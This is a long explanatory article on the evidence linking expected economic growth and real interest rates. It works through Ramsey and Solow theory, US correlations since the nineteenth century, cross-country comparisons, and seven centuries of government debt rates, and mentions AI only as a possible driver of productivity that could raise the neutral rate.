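# The empirical link between expected economic growth and long-run real interest rates

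## What are real interest rates, r* and expected growth, and why should they move together?

A real interest rate is the interest rate on a loan minus the inflation expected over the life of the loan. It measures how much more the lender expects to be able to buy when the loan is repaid. According to standard economic theory, real rates should be higher when expected growth is faster, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, and firms that expect better technology have more reason to invest. Economists have tested that claim for decades and still disagree about how well it holds.

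The answer matters to finance ministries, which need a path for the real rate to forecast debt. It also matters to central banks, where some officials have begun to argue that productivity growth from artificial intelligence (AI) could raise interest rates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026). And it matters to anyone who hopes to infer the market's expectations of AI from bond prices, as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes.

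### From nominal rates to r*

The nominal rate is the one written in the loan contract. Suppose a bank lends for a year at 5% and everyone expects prices to rise by 2%. The ex ante real rate, which subtracts expected inflation from the nominal rate, is 3%. If prices then rise by 4%, the ex post real rate, which subtracts actual inflation, is 1%. Decisions to save and invest depend on the ex ante rate, because nobody knows next year's inflation when the loan begins.

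Most historical records contain interest rates and prices but not expectations, so researchers have to estimate what people expected. Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, used a regression that forecasts each year's inflation from past inflation. Such forecasts can go wrong when inflation is changing fast. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when US consumer prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Choosing one number over the other moves the estimated real rate by one percentage point, as large as many of the changes economists want to explain.

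Rates also differ by the length of the loan. A long rate is roughly the average of the short rates that investors expect over the life of the loan, plus a term premium, the extra yield they want for tying up their money. If investors expect short real rates of 1% for five years and 2% for the next five, and want a term premium of half a percentage point, the ten-year real rate is 2%. Short rates swing more than long rates, but both follow a common trend. Barrett, Koch and colleagues (2023), in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, found that US real rates at maturities from one year to twenty had all fallen by about five percentage points over four decades.

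Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so investors can see the real yield without estimating expected inflation. The US Treasury has issued them since 1997 under the name TIPS. An investor who pays $1,000 for such a bond with a 2% coupon has a real yield of 2%. If prices rise by 3%, the principal becomes $1,030 and the year's interest about $20.60, so the investor's purchasing power grows by 2%. Real yields are an imperfect measure of the ex ante rate because they include a term premium and some compensation for holding bonds that are harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries. Chow and colleagues judge both distortions to be small compared with the error in estimating expected inflation.

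The neutral rate, written r*, is a benchmark rather than a rate that somebody pays. It is the real short-term rate at which output is at its potential and inflation is stable. If r* is 1%, a real policy rate of 3% restrains the economy and a real rate of −1% stimulates it. Barrett and colleagues give two examples. In 1979 the Federal Reserve raised its rate to almost 14%, about 5% in real terms, and inflation still climbed to nearly 15% the following year. After 2008 it cut the rate to about zero in both nominal and real terms, and inflation stayed low for much of the next decade. A real rate of 5% was too low in the first case and a real rate of zero was too high in the second, so r* must change over time.

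Economists cannot observe r\*, so they infer it from models of output, inflation and interest rates. The terms "natural rate" and "equilibrium rate" usually both refer to it. Economists have long linked r\* to growth. In his 1993 rule for setting interest rates, John Taylor put the equilibrium real rate at 2% because, as Hamilton and colleagues recount, that was close to his assumed steady growth rate of 2.2%. Many US estimates of r\* have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that the usual explanations are expected public debt and, on the growth side, expected productivity gains from AI.

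### Why people who expect to be richer save less

The best-known argument for the link starts from a household deciding whether to save a little more. If it consumes one unit less this year and lends that unit at the real rate r, it can consume 1 + r more units next year. A household that has already chosen its best plan cannot gain from this trade, so the interest must exactly offset two reasons it values the later consumption less. The first is impatience, ρ, which means the household values next year's satisfaction slightly less than this year's. The second is growth. If the household expects to consume more next year anyway, an extra unit then is worth less to it than an extra unit now, just as a hundred dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

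How much less depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when the interest rate changes. In the usual formulation, consumption growth of g lowers the value of an extra unit by about g/σ. Adding the two losses gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is expected growth in consumption per person. With ρ = 1%, σ = 1 and expected growth of 1%, the real rate is 2%. If expected growth rises to 2%, the real rate rises to 3%. If σ is instead 0.5, meaning that people are more reluctant to let their spending vary, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 2% gives 5%. The lower σ is, the more strongly the real rate responds to growth. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2, so an extra percentage point of growth could add anything from half a point to five points to the real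 rate. The equation therefore firmly predicts that higher expected growth raises the real rate, but gives only a very loose prediction of how much.

The real interest rate, r, depends on the borrowing and lending of households as a whole. When everybody expects to be richer, they all want to spend some of that future income today, but the goods do not exist yet and too few people are willing to lend. The real rate rises until people are willing to postpone that spending.

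Faster growth raises r* only if people expect it. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) shows this by simulating an economy in which wages and prices adjust slowly and productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than normal for ten years. If everyone foresees the surge, the central bank keeps its rate about 50 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher while it lasts. If the surge surprises people every year, r* does not change and the central bank cuts its rate by about 75 basis points, because cheaper production lowers inflation. Inflation also falls when the surge is foreseen, so r* must rise by more than 50 basis points in that case.

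Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller objected that real households may stick to their spending habits or may be unable to borrow against future income. Economists at the Chicago Fed then added habits to the model and made about a third of households live from one pay cheque to the next. The direction of the result did not change, even when 99% of households could not borrow or save, because those who can save still determine the rate. These results describe a model and do not yet show how actual economies behave.

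Expected growth raises the real rate in the formula, but uncertainty about future consumption lowers it, because people save more as a precaution. The reduction equals half the variance of consumption growth divided by σ². In ordinary times this is tiny: if σ = 1 and growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the rate falls by 0.02 percentage points. With a standard deviation of ten points, it would fall by half a point, so news that raises expected growth but also makes it much less predictable could leave the rate roughly unchanged.

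The argument can fail entirely. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that raises all incomes together does not make an extra unit of consumption less valuable, so nobody has a reason to save less. New goods can have the same effect by giving rich people more to want. Chow and colleagues treat both cases as exceptions and conclude that growth raises real rates only to the extent that it lowers the value of additional consumption.

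The Ramsey rule also predicts rates that are too high. Hamilton and colleagues insert common textbook values, impatience (ρ) of 4%, consumption growth of 2% and σ = 1, and get a safe real rate of 6%, far above what governments have normally paid. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle. Rates could still rise and fall with growth, since an error in the constant ρ would not change the slope, but the puzzle is a reason for caution about the formula's numbers.

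### Capital, technology and the number of workers

Firms' demand for capital gives another reason for growth and real interest rates to move together. In *Asset Returns and Economic Growth*, Baker, DeLong and Krugman (2005) describe a market in which savers supply capital, businesses demand it, and the rate of return is the price. Businesses want more capital, and will pay more for it, when better technology makes it more productive or when there are more workers to use it. They argue that the supply of saving responds only weakly to the return, because a higher return rewards saving but also lets people reach a given retirement income while saving less. Stronger demand for capital therefore mostly raises the return.

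In the growth model of Robert Solow, where people save a fixed share s of income, the return on capital settles at

return = α(n + g + δ)/s

where α is the share of income that goes to capital, n is growth of the labour force, g is growth of productivity and δ is depreciation. (This g is close to the one in the Ramsey rule, because consumption per person follows productivity in the long run.) If capital earns a third of income and people save a quarter of it, each extra point of growth adds about 1.3 points to the return.

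Baker and colleagues calculate that, after a change in growth, the ratio of capital to output takes about twenty years to move halfway to its new level, so a decade of data may capture only the early part of the adjustment.

This argument is about the return on business capital, not the safe rate. The two should move together as long as the gap between them is stable. But if investors become more fearful, or want government bonds more for their safety, the safe rate can fall while the return on capital does not.

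In the Solow model, growth in the number of workers and growth in productivity have the same effect on the real rate. The Ramsey rule includes growth per person but not population growth, n, because the standard version assumes that today's household cares about each future member as much as about itself. When population growth slows, the household has fewer future members to save for, so it saves less, which exactly offsets the fall in firms' demand for capital. Baker and colleagues find this much altruism implausible, especially when population growth comes from immigration and the future members are strangers. They add a parameter λ, which is 0 for full altruism and 1 for none, and with σ = 1 the rule becomes r = ρ + g + λn. In their example, the projected fall in the growth of US hours worked from 1.5% to 0.3% a year would leave the real rate unchanged with λ = 0 and lower it by 1.2 percentage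 points with λ = 1.

Overlapping-generations models replace the everlasting family with successive generations. In Peter Diamond's version, people work and save when young, then live on their savings when old. Each generation works with the capital that the previous one saved. When the next generation is small, there is more capital per worker and capital earns a lower return. Slower productivity growth has the same effect. Unlike in models with an everlasting family, the number of workers matters about as much as their productivity.

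The comparison of models below uses the formulas in Baker and colleagues, with a capital share of one third and a saving rate of one quarter.

| Model | Effect on the return of 1 point more productivity growth | Effect of 1 point more labour-force growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey, σ = 1 | 1 point | 0 to 1 point, depending on altruism |
| Solow | about 1.3 points | about 1.3 points |
| Diamond (overlapping generations) | about 1 point | about 1 point |

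The disagreement in the last column matters because GDP growth is the sum of growth in labour and growth in output per worker, so a link between real rates and GDP growth may reflect the effect of population growth. Lunsford and West (2018), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, therefore tested growth in hours worked separately from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

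### What makes the link hard to test

Over a business cycle, real rates and growth can move in opposite directions. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so when a central bank raises its nominal rate, inflation does not respond at once and the real rate rises too. Households and firms then spend less and growth slows, so high real rates coincide with low growth, with causation running from rates to growth. The standard American example is the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve raised rates high enough to bring down inflation and a prolonged recession followed. A researcher who compared individual years from that period would find a negative correlation but learn nothing about expected growth.

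The usual remedy is to average over whole cycles or decades, or to calculate a long-run correlation, which leaves out movements shorter than about ten years. Either method greatly reduces the number of separate observations. Even the US series that Hamilton and colleagues used, which begins in 1869, contains only fourteen separate decades, so one war or depression can change the result.

Open capital markets weaken the link between a country's own growth and its real interest rate. If savers can lend abroad, they will not accept much less at home, so a small country's real rate follows the world's. If a country that produces 2% of world output slows by one percentage point, world growth falls by 0.02 of a point, and the country's real rate need hardly change. Real rates can still differ somewhat between countries when investors expect real exchange rates to move, because investors care about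 returns in their own currency. But comparisons between financially open countries will tend to understate the effect of growth, so comparing world rates with world growth is a better test.

Investors in a large economy are less able to make up for slow growth at home by investing abroad. Baker and colleagues note that when British growth slowed before 1914, returns on British assets held up because investors sent more capital abroad, relative to the size of the economy, than any country has before or since. They thought the United States was very unlikely to do the same. For it to earn its historical 6.5% on shares with GDP growth of only 1.8%, they estimated that American companies' net investment abroad would have to produce a current account surplus of 6% of GDP at the start and a larger one every year after.

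Theory concerns expected growth in consumption per person, but most studies use realised growth in GDP. Using GDP is partly justified because consumption and output should grow at about the same rate over long periods. Hamilton and colleagues chose it after concluding from earlier research that the relation between consumption growth and real rates fits the data poorly. Using realised rather than expected growth is a bigger problem. If half of the variation in ten-year growth is unexpected, and the unexpected part is unrelated to interest rates, the estimated effect from a regression of real rates on realised growth will be half the true effect.

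The United States in the 1990s shows how actual and expected growth can differ. Productivity growth picked up in the middle of the decade, before the statistics showed it, and Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued against raising rates. By the end of the decade the data had confirmed the acceleration, and the Federal Reserve raised rates six times in less than a year. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, interprets the initial acceleration as a surprise and the later growth as something people had come to expect. Other things were also happening in 1999 and 2000, so the episode illustrates this distinction but doesn't prove it.

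Good evidence for the theory would therefore be a positive relation between ex ante safe real rates and expected growth per person over the same horizon, such as ten-year rates and ten-year growth. The relation should appear in different periods and not depend on one or two observations. The evidence would be stronger if news about future growth moved long-term real yields in the same direction while monetary policy and public borrowing stayed the same. The effect should also be a plausible size, with real rates rising by roughly 0.5 to 5 percentage points for each percentage point of expected growth.

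It would be strong evidence against the theory if real rates stayed flat or fell when well-measured growth expectations rose, in long samples that account for world growth. A negative correlation over a few business cycles would not be enough, nor would a single open economy whose real rate did not respond to its own growth. Even a zero correlation over a century might not refute the theory, because, as Lunsford and West point out, the predicted sign need appear in a raw correlation only if growth is a dominant influence on the real rate. Growth could raise real rates exactly as the Ramsey rule implies and still explain little of their history if ageing, foreign saving or government borrowing moved them more.

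## Have growth and real rates moved together since the nineteenth century?

Long historical series show no reliable relation between growth and real interest rates. In the United States, the correlation is positive in some periods and negative in others, and leaving out one or two observations often reverses it. The relation appears stronger after 1950 than before, and stronger for growth in hours worked than for growth in productivity.

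### American business cycles and decades

Hamilton and colleagues joined three short-term interest rates into one American series. They used the rate on commercial paper (short-term borrowing by companies) for 1857 to 1913, the Federal Reserve's discount rate for 1914 to 1953, and the overnight rate between banks after that. To estimate expected inflation in each year, they fitted a simple equation to the previous thirty years of data:

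expected inflation = c + φ × last year's inflation

If c is 1% and φ is 0.5, inflation of 4% last year produces a forecast of 3%. They re-estimated c and φ each year because the persistence of inflation had changed over time. In the nineteenth century φ was close to zero in most countries. People could infer little about the next year's inflation from a year of high inflation, so changes in the nominal rate were mostly changes in the real rate. By the First World War inflation had become persistent, and people who had just seen prices rise had good reason to expect further increases.

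The resulting real rate averaged 4.2% before the First World War and 1.3% after the Second. Almost every other country in the data had a similar drop. Hamilton and colleagues suggest three reasons, none of which is slower growth: early lending was riskier, lightly regulated markets relied on interest rates rather than credit limits to balance supply and demand, and people with shorter lives had less reason to wait for their money.

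To test the link with growth, they averaged the real rate and GDP growth over each business cycle, from one peak to the next. Across the seven cycles in their quarterly data, which ended between 1969 and 2007, the correlation was −0.40. The negative sign is due to one cycle, which ended in 1981 after little more than a year. Growth averaged 1.4% and the real rate 6.0% during that cycle, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Without it, the correlation is +0.32. There is a good case for dropping it, since such a short cycle averages out very little. But the positive result is fragile too. The correlation falls to −0.01 when estimates of potential output replace actual GDP, and to 0.17 when actual inflation replaces forecast inflation.

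They repeated the exercise with annual data, which cover 29 cycles, and with ten-year averages. In all four samples below, a small change reverses the sign of the relationship between growth and real rates.

| Averages compared | Correlation, all observations | Correlation after leaving some out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cycles ending 1969–2007 | −0.40 | +0.32 without the cycle ending in 1981 |
| 29 cycles ending 1873–2007 | +0.23 | −0.23 without the cycles ending in 1920 and 1948 |
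| Ten-year averages, 1968–2014 | +0.39 | −0.19 without the years after 2007 |
| Ten-year averages, 1879–2014 | −0.25 | +0.31 without 1930–1950 |

The cycles ending in 1920 and 1948 both followed a world war. Output shrank by about 2.5% a year as military spending collapsed, and inflation pushed real rates below zero. Those two cycles make the correlation across all 29 cycles positive, but they have little to do with households saving more because they expect slow growth. The positive correlation for 1968 to 2014 also comes from a few unusual years, those after 2007, when a financial crisis reduced growth and the Federal Reserve cut its rate to about zero. The crisis could have caused both the slow growth and the low real rates.

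Hamilton and colleagues chose which observations to remove after looking at the plots. Anyone who searches for influential points will find some, so the exercise shows that the correlations are weak but not whether the true relationship is positive or negative. They concluded that other influences dominate average real rates, and that nobody should count on slower growth to lower the equilibrium rate within one or two business cycles.

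### Productivity and hours worked

Lunsford and West tested more than thirty variables, including hours worked and productivity, using American data that mostly run from 1890 to 2016. They measured long-run correlations in two ways, the simpler of which was to correlate ten-year moving averages.

The other uses a method developed by Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson. It treats each series as a sum of waves of different lengths, keeps only the waves that take more than ten years to complete, and correlates what is left. Ordinary margins of error are valid only if a series keeps returning to a fixed average. But a shock to real rates might last for decades or never fade, and there are too few decades of data to tell. The method therefore allows for the whole range of possibilities, from shocks that fade quickly to shocks that are permanent. It averages the estimated correlation over them, giving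 more weight to those that fit the data better, and makes the margin of error wide enough to be valid for any of them.

The brackets below show 68% confidence intervals, which miss the true value about one time in three. Lunsford and West chose this lenient standard because, with so few decades of data, they could detect almost nothing under a stricter one.

| Growth in | 1890–2016, moving averages | 1890–2016, allowing for drift | 1950–2016, moving averages | 1950–2016, allowing for drift |
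|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP per person | −0.15 | −0.02 (−0.19 to 0.13) | 0.61 | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.43) |
| US consumption per person | 0.06 | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.56 | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.60) |
| US total factor productivity | −0.55 | −0.31 (−0.50 to −0.08) | −0.23 | −0.18 (−0.46 to 0.06) |
| US hours worked | 0.31 | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.43) | 0.81 | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.65) |
| World GDP per person | 0.09 | 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.34) | 0.05 | −0.02 (−0.50 to 0.27) |

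GDP growth and the real rate moved together only after 1950. Between 1914 and 1945, their ten-year averages moved in opposite directions almost every year. Even after 1950, the strength of the relation depends on the method. Moving averages give a correlation of 0.61, but the estimate that allows for drift is 0.16, with an interval that includes zero.

Consumption growth, the variable in the Ramsey rule, fits the theory better. After 1950 its correlation with the real rate is positive by every method, and every interval excludes zero. This is probably the best support for the theory in the long series, although it rests on fewer than seven decades of data. The full sample shows no relation, perhaps partly because the data are poorer. For the years after 1950, Lunsford and West could exclude durable goods such as cars, which people buy in one year and use for many. For the longer period they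 had only total spending.

The productivity results are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. All six of Lunsford and West's estimates of the relationship between TFP growth and real rates are negative. The Depression and the Second World War account for some of this, because productivity grew quickly in those years while real rates were low. But productivity growth also rose from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s while real rates fell. The evidence for a negative relationship is weaker after 1950, with two of the three intervals including zero.

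Lunsford and West do not explain the negative correlation. Unexpected productivity gains could produce it, because central banks may respond to them by cutting rates, as in the Chicago Fed's simulation. In that case the correlation would not be evidence about the effect of expected growth. This explanation is less convincing for a trend that lasted two decades, since people had time to notice it.

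Hansen and Seshadri also found a negative relation in *Uncovering the Relationship between Real Interest Rates and Economic Growth* (2013), an earlier analysis for a project funded by the US Social Security Administration. They compared long-term government bond rates with growth in productivity and real wages from 1901 to 2011, and with GDP growth from 1930. They estimated how growth in one year relates to interest rates in the same year and in the years before and after, then added up the results, rather than filtering out short movements. Their six estimates range from −0.09 to −0.32 and average −0.20. Taken literally, the estimate for productivity means that one extra percentage point of growth lowers the real rate by about two thirds of a point.

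The data do not justify taking Hansen and Seshadri's result literally. All six 90% intervals include zero, and one of the two for GDP growth runs from −0.66 to 0.56. The estimates for real wages are positive in the years after 1952. Hansen and Seshadri also subtracted actual rather than expected inflation, so their real rates include the inflation surprises of two world wars. Their result does not independently confirm the one for TFP, because both come from the same country and mostly the same years.

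Hours worked correlate positively with real rates, as predicted, in both periods and by every method. In the Solow and overlapping-generations models, however, hours and productivity should have the same effect, so those models cannot easily explain why their correlations with real rates have different signs. Lunsford and West suspect that changes in working habits are part of the explanation. When existing adults take jobs or work longer weeks, firms need more capital but the number of savers does not grow. Population ageing also affects hours, and several measures of age structure correlate with real rates in the expected direction.

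If hours, rather than productivity, account for most of the postwar correlation between real rates and GDP, that correlation is poor evidence that faster technical progress raises real rates. The result for hours should also be treated with caution, because with a 68% standard and more than thirty candidate variables, roughly a third of those with no true relation to real rates would appear related to them on any single measure. Hours meet the standard on all three measures in both periods, which is better than chance would usually produce, but the measures use the same data and the periods overlap.

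Uncertainty has a more consistent relation with real rates than GDP growth does. Real rates were lower when stock returns were more volatile, in both periods and by all three methods. With the moving averages, the correlation is −0.59 for the full sample and −0.34 after 1950. The negative sign is consistent with precautionary saving or a move into safe assets, but the size is surprising because uncertainty has only a very small effect in the usual formula.

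### Comparing countries

Data from many countries could make up for the small number of decades in any one of them. Hamilton and colleagues calculated average growth and average real rates for up to 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over four periods that all end in 2014. The correlation between the two across countries is 0.23 over ten years, 0.63 over twenty, 0.42 over thirty and 0.36 over about forty.

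These correlations are all positive, as theory predicts, but they depend on a few countries. Between 1984 and 2014 Australia had both the fastest growth of the 15 countries, at 3.3% a year, and the highest real rate, at 3.8%. Without Australia the correlation falls from 0.42 to about −0.02. The strongest correlation, 0.63 for 1994 to 2014, depends on Australia and South Korea. Recalculating it from the published averages for the other 16 countries gives 0.05.

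If capital moves freely between countries, growth and real interest rates should be only weakly related across them. In *Interest Rates and Economic Growth*, Bosworth (2014) studied several large economies and also found only a weak relation between the two. He concluded that capital markets are so integrated that it makes little sense to forecast a country's interest rate from domestic conditions alone.

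Hamilton and colleagues found that even the American real rate tended to move strongly toward a long-run world rate, roughly the median country's average real rate over the previous thirty years. When the American rate was one percentage point above the world rate, it tended to fall by 0.4 points the following year, while the world rate hardly moved. Neither rate tended to return to a fixed level of its own. The American rate still did not track the world rate closely, since a typical shock moved it by more than 2.5 points in a single year.

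If national rates follow a world rate, world growth should matter more than national growth. The correlations between world GDP growth and the American real rate in the table above do not support this, since they are small in the full sample and about zero after 1950. But one country's short-term rate is a noisy measure of the world rate.

*Why so low for so long?* (Borio, Disyatat and colleagues, 2017) tests the relation across 19 advanced economies since 1870, using ten-year government bond yields and excluding both world wars. The correlation between the median country's real rate and median GDP growth is +0.37 for 1985 to 2017 but −0.28 for the whole period. For productivity growth, the correlations are +0.49 and −0.29. Since the recent correlation with productivity growth is positive, the negative one found in the United States may not be general.

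They also split each country's growth into the world average and the country's deviation from it, and estimated the effect of each, controlling for population growth, age structure, life expectancy, inequality and the price of capital goods. After 1950, an extra percentage point of world growth was associated with a real rate 0.14 percentage points higher, a result significant at the 1% level. A country's deviation had no clear effect. Open capital markets should produce this pattern, which holds both before and after 1980.

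Still, this is modest support for the theory. The effect is well below the 0.5 to 5 points that the Ramsey rule makes plausible. That may be because the estimate uses annual growth, much of which varies with booms and recessions rather than the trend. The effect of world growth was close to zero under the gold standard and negative between the wars. Some other estimates from the same regressions are hard to believe, such as an increase of almost 18 points in real rates for each extra point of world population growth after 1980. The regressions probably cannot separate the effects of variables that trend together.

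### Monetary regimes

Borio and colleagues take the unstable results as a reason to doubt most economists' assumption that a central bank can move the real rate for only a few years, after which saving and investment determine it. They found that lasting shifts in real rates coincided with moves between monetary regimes, such as the gold standard, the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after the Second World War, and inflation targeting. Under the gold standard, real rates in the United States and Britain were fairly stable even though the supposed influences on saving and investment varied a good deal.

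They also attribute the similarity of rates across countries more to countries following the monetary policy of whichever economy dominates world finance than to common changes in saving and investment. The journal version, *Why So Low for So Long?* (2022), also casts doubt on the view that saving and investment drive real rates over long periods.

The finding about regimes is open to the same objection as the findings about growth. The world has had only a few monetary regimes since 1870, and several began after a war or a period of high inflation, when much else was changing. Real rates shifted at about the same time as the regimes, which suggests a link, but so few cases cannot establish that the regimes caused the shifts. The work provides stronger evidence that the other explanations are unstable than that its own is correct.

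### Why 127 years contain so little evidence

The American data from 1890 to 2016 cover only 12 separate decades. A ten-year moving average yields 118 overlapping observations, each sharing nine of its ten years with the next. When Lunsford and West used only every tenth observation, the estimated correlations barely changed.

Twelve observations are too few to detect a moderate relation. Suppose the Ramsey rule holds exactly with σ = 1, expected growth varies between decades with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and everything else that affects the real rate has a combined standard deviation of two points. The correlation between expected growth and the real rate is then about 0.45. If half the variance of actual growth is unexpected, the real rate's correlation with actual growth is about 0.3.

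With twelve independent decades, a sample correlation has to be larger than about 0.58 to pass the usual 5% significance test. If the true correlation were 0.3, the estimate would pass that test only about 15% of the time and would have the wrong sign about one time in six. With seven business cycles, it would have the wrong sign about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting the correlation would require roughly 85 decades of data.

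A further problem is that two unrelated series that drift without returning to a fixed average will often rise or fall together for decades. Borio and colleagues' results for life expectancy are an example. Its correlation with the median real rate from 1985 to 2017 is −0.87, consistent with the idea that longer lives lower real rates. Life expectancy also rose between the world wars and for most of the postwar period, yet the relation is positive in the simple regressions for 1920 to 1938 and for 1950 to 2016. When they added a straight-line time trend to such regressions, most of the apparent relations disappeared or changed sign.

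The American real rate has made only three long moves since 1890. It fell until the mid-1940s, rose until about 1980, and then fell again. Any variable that happened to turn at similar times will appear to explain these moves, and the number of independent observations may be closer to three than to twelve.

Wars add extreme observations. Lunsford and West's real rate averages about 1% over the full period but fell to −17.7% in 1917, when prices soared but nominal rates hardly rose. In the 1940s the US authorities capped the rate on 90-day Treasury bills at 0.375% and kept caps in place while inflation climbed as high as 25%. Lunsford and West's moving averages of government deficits and real rates have a correlation of −0.56 for 1890 to 2016, although most theories imply that deficits raise real rates. The correlation is negative in part because the government borrowed heavily in wartime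 while holding rates down.

Years in which the government fixed the interest rate are a poor test of a theory about how savers and borrowers determine it, so leaving out 1930 to 1950 is more reasonable than leaving out most other periods. Without those years, Hamilton and colleagues' ten-year averages have a correlation of 0.31. That is close to the figure in the example above, but with so few decades left it could easily be chance. Excluding wars also does not always make the data fit the theory, since the correlation of −0.28 for the median of 19 countries already leaves out both world wars.

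The long series count against the view that changes in growth have been the main cause of changes in real rates. If expected growth had caused half the variation in real rates, its correlation with them would be about 0.7. The correlation for actual growth, which includes unexpected growth, would be about 0.5. If Lunsford and West's intervals are doubled in width to approximate 95% intervals, the upper limit on the correlation between real rates and GDP growth since 1890 is about 0.4 with the least precise of their three methods and lower with the other two.

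These results cannot show whether growth has no effect on real rates or has an effect of the size the Ramsey rule implies that is hidden by larger influences. A real but undetectable link is easy to believe for GDP and consumption, because the postwar estimates are mostly positive and the earlier ones come from decades of war and depression. It is harder to believe for productivity, because the American estimates are negative in both periods and the positive result for 19 countries covers only the years since the 1980s.

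## What happened to real rates when growth accelerated in the Industrial Revolution?

Real rates fell during the Industrial Revolution, the largest lasting acceleration of growth on record. Income per person had grown by a small fraction of a percent a year for centuries, but after about 1800 it grew by one to two percent a year in the leading economies. The Ramsey rule implies that, all else equal, real rates should have risen by roughly one to two percentage points with σ = 1, or two to four with σ = 0.5. Instead, the average real rate on long-term government debt was about two points lower in the nineteenth century than in the three centuries before, and lower still in the twentieth.

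### Seven centuries of government debt

In *Eight centuries of global real interest rates, R-G, and the ‘suprasecular’ decline*, Schmelzing (2020) collected interest rates from archives, printed documents and earlier histories. The data cover 78% of the output of advanced economies. He found that real rates declined by 0.6 to 1.6 basis points a year since the late Middle Ages, across several kinds of asset.

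In *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) analysed an updated version of the data for Italy, Britain, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Spain, the United States and Japan, weighting each country by its GDP. The data for 1311 to 1850 include 16,479 nominal rates, about four per country per year. They used debt with a maturity of about ten years because governments sold long-term debt centuries before they regularly sold short-term debt. Venice began selling long-term debt in 1262, whereas the US Treasury auctioned its first bill in 1929.

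*The 'Buying and Selling of Money for Time'* (2015) explains that medieval lenders disguised interest to get around bans on usury, and that the rates historians can calculate vary widely with the borrower and the type of loan. Schmelzing left out loans repaid in kind and set aside 339 loans that rulers had forced on their lenders, most often at 0%. For years without data, he drew straight lines between known rates. Most of the gaps are in the first two centuries, and Rogoff and colleagues got the same main results without those years.

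They estimated expected inflation from inflation over the previous seven years, with weights falling from 33% on the latest year to 3% on the earliest. If prices rose by 9% last year and were flat for the six years before that, expected inflation is 3%. A bad harvest could cause such a jump, but people who had lived through several would probably not have expected prices to keep rising. The estimates must therefore be wrong for many individual years, but most of these errors should cancel out over a century.

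The table below uses period averages from Rogoff and colleagues, in percent per year. Growth per person is output growth minus population growth. The last column shows how impatient people must have been for the Ramsey rule to hold with σ = 1.

| Period | Output growth | Population growth | Growth per person | Real rate | Implied impatience (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.31 | 11.17 | 10.9 |
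| 1500–1800 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 5.87 | 5.7 |
| 1800–1914 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 3.67 | 2.6 |
| 1914–2021 | 2.99 | 0.81 | 2.18 | 1.14 | −1.0 |

With impatience fixed at its level for 1500 to 1800, the rule predicts a real rate of 6.7% for the nineteenth century and 7.9% for the period since 1914. The actual rates were 3.1 and 6.7 percentage points lower. Models in which population growth also raises the return on capital are even less accurate, because population growth rose too.

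### The trend and its breaks

A straight line fitted to the global series falls by just over 1.7 basis points a year, or about 12 percentage points since 1318. Rogoff and colleagues tested whether real rates return to this line after a shock or drift away from it permanently. The global series scores −6.17 on their main test, below the −3.48 threshold for rejecting permanent drift at the 1% level. The test also rejects permanent drift in each of the eight countries. Before 1914, half of a typical shock disappeared within about one and a half to two and a half years, compared with about seven years between 1914 and 1980.

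Most earlier studies could not rule out permanent drift, possibly because their samples were shorter. In simulations by Rogoff and colleagues, the test detected the return to trend almost every time with 700 years of data but only 63% of the time with 50 years. They later reported the same pattern for short-term rates in *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data*. The decline in real rates does not appear in the last 150 years taken alone, according to *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

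If faster growth had pushed rates to a permanently higher path, there might be a break in the series around 1800. One test, which searches the whole of each series for sudden shifts away from the trend, found none in the global series and four in the British series. Rogoff and colleagues connect one of the four, in 1814, with the Napoleonic Wars, but an independent British series that starts in 1703 has no break. A second test examines five dates chosen in advance. The most consistent breaks are at the Black Death and in 1557, when Spain, France and the Dutch States General all defaulted. None of the five dates falls between 1694 and 1914, so this test provides little evidence about the Industrial Revolution. A search for sudden shifts could also miss an effect that built up over a century.

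The period averages provide only weak evidence that faster growth held up real rates. Measured between period midpoints, the real rate fell by about 2.2 basis points a year up to the seventeenth century and by only 1.1 from then to the nineteenth, which is consistent with such an effect. But the decline then sped up to 2.3 basis points a year, although growth was faster than ever.

Rogoff and colleagues conclude that productivity and population are not convincing causes of long-run changes in real rates. After removing all movements shorter than a century, they estimate a correlation of −0.45 between real rates and output growth, and nearly the same for population growth. They call these results statistically significant, but only by a lenient standard. For output growth, the 67% interval (−0.80 to −0.11) excludes zero, but the 90% interval (−0.85 to 0.10) includes it. Seven centuries contain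 only about seven movements of that length, so the evidence amounts to one rise in growth during one long fall in rates. That is enough to reject the idea that growth has been the main influence on real rates, but not to measure growth's effect with other influences held constant.

### English land before 1800

Returns on private English property also fell. Gregory Clark (1988), in *The Cost of Capital and Medieval Agricultural Technique*, studied farmland and rent charges from 1151 to 1850. A rent charge was a fixed yearly payment secured on land, which the landowner sold for a lump sum. A buyer who paid £10 for £1 a year earned 10%. Clark found that the rate of return before 1350 was at least two and a half times its level after 1750.

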